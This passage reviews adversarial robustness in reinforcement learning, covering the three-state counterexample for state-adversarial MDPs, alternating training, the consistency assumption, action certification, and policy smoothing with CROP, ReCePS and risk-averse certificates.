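| Best ordinary policy: move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move on with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
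| Move on with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

A deterministic policy that moves on for some observations and stays for others always earns zero, because the adversary can show whichever observation triggers the wrong action. The only deterministic policies the adversary cannot manipulate are "always move on" and "always stay", which earn 33.7 and 0 from S1. A policy that ignores the observation and chooses at random whether to move on earns more from S1 than either.

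The adversary can also show the same observation at every step, so a memoryless policy can do no better than one that moves on with a fixed probability. From S1, the best such probability is about 0.1, for a return of 60.7. From S2, the best return is 100, but the agent can earn it only by never moving on, which earns nothing from S1. No stationary policy is therefore best in every state. Zhang and colleagues used this example to prove that an SA-MDP need not have an optimal policy.

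This result matters less if every episode starts in the same place. With a known start and finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy is best for that start, though it may have to be random. Memory can remove the problem. An agent with memory that always starts in S1 can move once and then stay in S2, earning a return of 100 without using its observations. Zhang and colleagues suggested history-dependent policies for later work, and their 2021 agents with an LSTM were a step in that direction.

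### Alternating training can go round in circles

The same three states show how alternating training can fail to settle. Suppose each side finds its best response to the other in turn:

1. The agent starts with the best ordinary policy, which moves on when it sees S1 and stays when it sees S2.
2. The adversary shows S2 when the state is S1, and S1 in the other two states. The agent's return falls from 100 to 0.
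3. The agent learns the opposite rule, staying when it sees S1 and moving on when it sees S2. Its return is 100 again.
4. The adversary shows S1 in S1, and S2 in the other two states. The return falls to 0, and the agent's best response is the policy it started with.

If training stops just after an agent update, the measured return against the latest adversary is 100, but a retrained adversary would reduce it to 0. An agent that chooses randomly between its two rules at every step moves on half the time, and no adversary can exploit this policy. GRAD keeps its old policies for a similar reason.

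ATLA updates both networks in small steps, so its behaviour need not be this extreme, but there is no general proof that it converges. Repeatedly applying the adversary's exact Bellman equation always converges when the agent is frozen. Li and colleagues proved that the corresponding update is not a contraction when the agent also changes its policy. In their counterexample, a single update can move two nearby estimates of Q arbitrarily far apart. They proved convergence only to a solution near the ordinary optimum, and only for environments whose rewards and transitions change smoothly.

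### Whether the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

Li and colleagues accept the three-state example but regard such cases as rare. Their 2024 argument assumes that, for every state s, the best action is the same at s and at every observation in B(s) (the consistency assumption). The best action here is the one with the highest value under Q*, the exact optimal Q function without an attack, not under a trained network.

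If the assumption holds, the ordinary optimal policy takes the same action at every observation the adversary may show in a given state, so no attack can change its actions. It earns the same return with and without an attack, and no policy can earn more, so it is also the best policy under attack. In this case, robustness requires no loss of natural reward. The three-state example breaks the assumption because B(s) contains states that need different actions.

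Taken literally, the assumption that the best action is the same in any two states within ε of each other implies that a single action is best everywhere a robot can go. Any continuous path between two of the robot's states can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The best action has to be the same at both ends of each step, so it has to be the same at both ends of the path.

Li and colleagues answer that the exceptions are few. They proved that these lie only within ε of states where two actions tie or where Q* jumps, and estimated the size of this set as roughly ε^d in d dimensions. That estimate fits isolated points, but ties usually form a boundary between regions with different best actions. If such a boundary divides a square of side 1 down the middle, the states within ε = 0.01 of it cover 2% of the square, while ε² would be 0.01%. In Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example,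 a set of size about 2ε remains open to attack.

The agent can also visit a small set of states constantly. A controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right keeps the pole near upright most of the time, and this is where the better push switches between left and right. An attacker can therefore cause the wrong push at many steps.

Near a tie, however, the wrong action costs little, which gives a more defensible version of the argument. Suppose Q*(s, a) changes by at most L for each unit of change in s. The action that is best at a false observation is then at most 2Lε worse than the best one at the true state, so an attack costs the optimal policy at most

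2Lε / (1 − γ)

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2. This bound needs no consistency assumption, but it fails where Q* jumps, such as at the edge of a cliff, and an attacker would want to target those states.

Atari games suit the assumption much better. Two different Pong screens differ by at least one moved object, which changes some pixels by far more than 1/255, so no path of small steps leads from one real screen to another. A screen altered by one grey level still shows the same situation. The experiments are consistent with this. On all four games, CAR-DQN's natural reward and its reward under ten-step PGD stayed close throughout training, over five random seeds. PGD might have been too weak to lower the reward, so the certification rates of the version trained on bounds, above 0.94 in all four games, are better evidence.

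Even these rates show only that a high-scoring policy's actions can stay nearly constant under perturbations of up to 1/255. Q* is unknown for these games, so the experiments cannot check the assumption directly. They also do not extend to attacks such as SHIFT that move or erase an object. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* extends the argument to PPO within a restricted model, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP. For a robot, though, the best torque usually changes slightly with posture, so the best actions at neighbouring states can agree only approximately.

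### Certified actions and other episodes

An action certification rate describes only the episodes used to measure it. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified every frame of their test episodes, but a new episode may start differently or contain different random events, and so pass through states that no one has checked.

Test episodes can still support a statistical claim about new ones. If 50 random episodes are all certified at every step, then with 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of all episodes contain an uncertified step. An attack can lower a Pong score by at most 42 points in those episodes, so if the average score without an attack is 21, the average under any attack is at least about 18.6.

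This calculation depends on certifying whole episodes, because a single changed action can lead the agent to unchecked states. If 99% of steps were certified and uncertified steps occurred independently, only about four in 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would be certified at every step.

The CARRL method (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses output bounds while the agent acts. It computes the lowest Q value each action could have across all true states compatible with the observation, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee covers only the network's estimate of Q. If the network wrongly values a dangerous action at 50, a proof that an attack cannot push the estimate below 45 does not guarantee anything about the reward the agent will receive.

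### Policy smoothing

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues wrote that a "certified reward" was impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the environments are too complex. A year later, Kumar and colleagues avoided this difficulty by treating the environment as a black box. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent sees it. The noise makes a slightly perturbed observation look like a clean one much of the time.

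The attacker's budget B covers the whole episode. If ε_t is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

√(‖ε_1‖² + ‖ε_2‖² + …) ≤ B

with l_2 norms throughout. The attacker may spend everything on one decisive frame or spread it over many. Suppose the smoothed agent reaches some chosen total reward with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches that reward with probability at least

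Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table gives this guaranteed probability for several values.

| Probability without attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The same formula holds for image classifiers, but the proof for agents is harder because the attacker can react. Suppose an agent turns left whenever its noisy reading is positive. An attacker who sees it turn left learns something about the noise and can use that to choose the next perturbation. The agent's readings then no longer follow a shifted normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that reacting does not lower the guarantee. Such an attacker can do no more harm than one who uses the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation, because the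 normal noise has the same distribution in every direction and only the total length of the perturbation matters.

They call the bound tight, meaning that some environment and policy reach it exactly. Their example is a one-step game in which the action depends on whether a single number exceeds a threshold. In a real game, the agent may keep much more reward than the bound guarantees.

To estimate p, they played 10,000 episodes with noise and subtracted a margin for sampling error, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. For games with many possible scores, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so even an agent that earned the top score in all 10,000 episodes would count as reaching it with a probability of only 98.6%. If the lowest score is zero, that agent's guaranteed average falls below half the top score once B exceeds 2.2σ. Playing a hundred times as many episodes would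 raise this limit only to about 3σ.

These episodes take the most computation. In use, the agent draws one noise vector and runs its network once per step. The method also works for continuous actions, and it accounts for random starts and chance events, because p is an average over complete episodes. The guarantee applies only to the agent with noise, and only in an environment that behaves like the test environment.

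Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack at the same budget, so the certificates are strong enough to be useful there. When they attacked the smoothed agents, the agents kept much more reward than their certified minimum. They could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

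A shared l_2 budget is hard to compare with the l_∞ budgets in most of the literature. Changing every pixel by one grey level (1/255) uses an l_2 budget of about 0.33 per frame, or 3.3 over the roughly 100 steps that one point of Pong takes. If the agent wins 99% of points without an attack, guaranteeing that it wins even half of them under this attack would require noise with σ of about 1.4, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. Policy smoothing therefore cannot certify Pong against the standard attack of 1/255 at every step, although output bounds certify nearly every action against it. Smoothing can certify the game against a larger change to a single frame, which a per-step budget of 1/255 excludes.

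The formula does not include the length of the game. Reducing an agent's score over a full game of Pong should take more perturbation than winning one point from it, but the certificate does not account for this. Kumar and colleagues confirmed in tests on the full game that their certificates do not scale with its length.

### CROP and ReCePS

In 2022 Wu, Li, Huang and colleagues published CROP, a framework that certifies both single actions and total reward. According to the review in Li, Panda and Xiang's 2026 paper, it first averages the Q function over normal noise around the observation. Averaging limits how fast the values can change, so a large enough gap between the best two actions protects the choice. If their averaged values are q₁ and q₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, the general theory of smoothing protects the action within an l_2 radius of

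(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

The radius is 0.29σ for values of 0.8 and 0.6, but only 0.025σ for values of 0.52 and 0.50. Many steps in a game resemble the second case, because one action rarely decides the whole return.

CROP has two ways to certify the total reward. Global smoothing runs many noisy episodes and computes a statistical lower limit, much as Kumar and colleagues do. Local smoothing finds the steps at which an attack could change the action, follows every action the attack could cause, and repeats the check in the resulting states. The lowest total reward on any branch is the certificate. This search covers the unvisited states that per-action certificates leave out, but it can become very large. If an attack could cause either of two actions at each of 20 steps, the search may have to follow more than a million branches, and random events would add more.

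*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, describes CROP's guarantee as covering an attacker who does not adapt to earlier steps. The paper's method, ReCePS, allows an adaptive attacker. An attack changes how likely each possible episode is, and the noise limits how far it can change these probabilities. ReCePS searches all probability distributions within that limit for the one with the lowest average reward. These distributions include every one the attacker can produce and usually others, so the result is a valid lower limit on the average reward under attack. The search reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which a program can solve using sampled episodes.

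The distance between distributions depends on the type of attack. ReCePS handles l_2 and l_1 changes to observations, as well as l_0 attacks, which are measured by how many of the agent's actions the attacker replaces. Mu and colleagues found that more noise makes the policy more robust up to a point, after which it lowers the reward too much. The formula for policy smoothing shows the same trade-off. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 90% at σ = 0.3. Against an attack budget of 0.1, its guaranteed success rate is 91% with the lower noise and 83% with the higher noise. Against a budget of 0.3, those rates fall to 25% and 61%.

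### Certificates that count the risk of a bad episode

An average can hide rare disasters. In September 2026 Li, Panda and Xiang extended ReCePS to an objective that penalises variation between episodes:

(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · total reward) ], with β < 0

For small β this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A policy that always earns 0.8 and one that earns 1 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest both have a mean of 0.8, but at β = −0.6 the second is worth only about 0.75.

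Risk-averse training raised the certified reward, but only up to a point. In Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then worsened at −0.8. CartPole and a machine-repair problem showed a similar rise and fall. In the repair problem, wear is measured from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2 before the machine breaks down and 5 afterwards. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier. If wear of 8.5 appears as 7.5, a policy that repairs from level 5 still repairs the machine, but one that waits for level 8 does not. An agent that is too risk-averse pays for unnecessary repairs.

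In Lunar Lander, differences between policies at large budgets may reflect the worst episodes in the sample rather than proven robustness. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets ran up to 1, or 20 times that. Under the policy smoothing formula, an agent that reaches a given reward in 99% of unattacked episodes is no longer guaranteed to reach it even half the time once the budget exceeds about 0.12. Well beyond that budget, a valid certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest reward the environment allows.

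The l_1 certificates are also weaker than they need to be. Every perturbation within an l_1 budget is also within the l_2 budget of the same size, so the l_2 certificate covers it. If an agent wins 99% of its episodes and the budget equals σ, the l_2 method guarantees a 91% win rate, while the distance that Li, Panda and Xiang use for l_1 guarantees only 61%.

Another problem affects norms with p above 2, which their theory covers but their experiments do not. They assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' proof justifies this assumption for l_2, and the l_1 case follows from it. With an l_4 budget, however, the attacker can reach a greater l_2 length by spreading the attack over time. In CartPole, where each observation has four numbers, an l_4 budget of ε allows an l_2 length of 1.4ε in the first step but 4.5ε over 100 steps. A certificate that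 considers only the first step could therefore overstate the agent's robustness.

### Training agents to work with noise

An ordinary agent may perform badly when its observations are noisy, and the reward guaranteed by a smoothing certificate cannot exceed what the agent earns with noise. Kumar and colleagues therefore added noise during training as well as testing. In 2024 Sun, Gao and Weng reported in *Breaking the Barrier* that existing smoothed agents earned low rewards even without an attack. To address this, they introduced S-DQN and S-PPO, versions of DQN and PPO designed for smoothed agents.

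Better training can improve a certificate without any change to the proof. At a budget equal to σ, raising the success rate under noise from 90% to 99% lifts the guaranteed rate from 61% to 91%. Sun, Gao and Weng reported stronger guarantees, and higher rewards with and without attacks. They also designed an attack specifically for smoothed agents, which lowered rewards more than existing attacks did. Some of the robustness that earlier smoothed agents showed beyond their certificates may therefore have been due to weak attacks.
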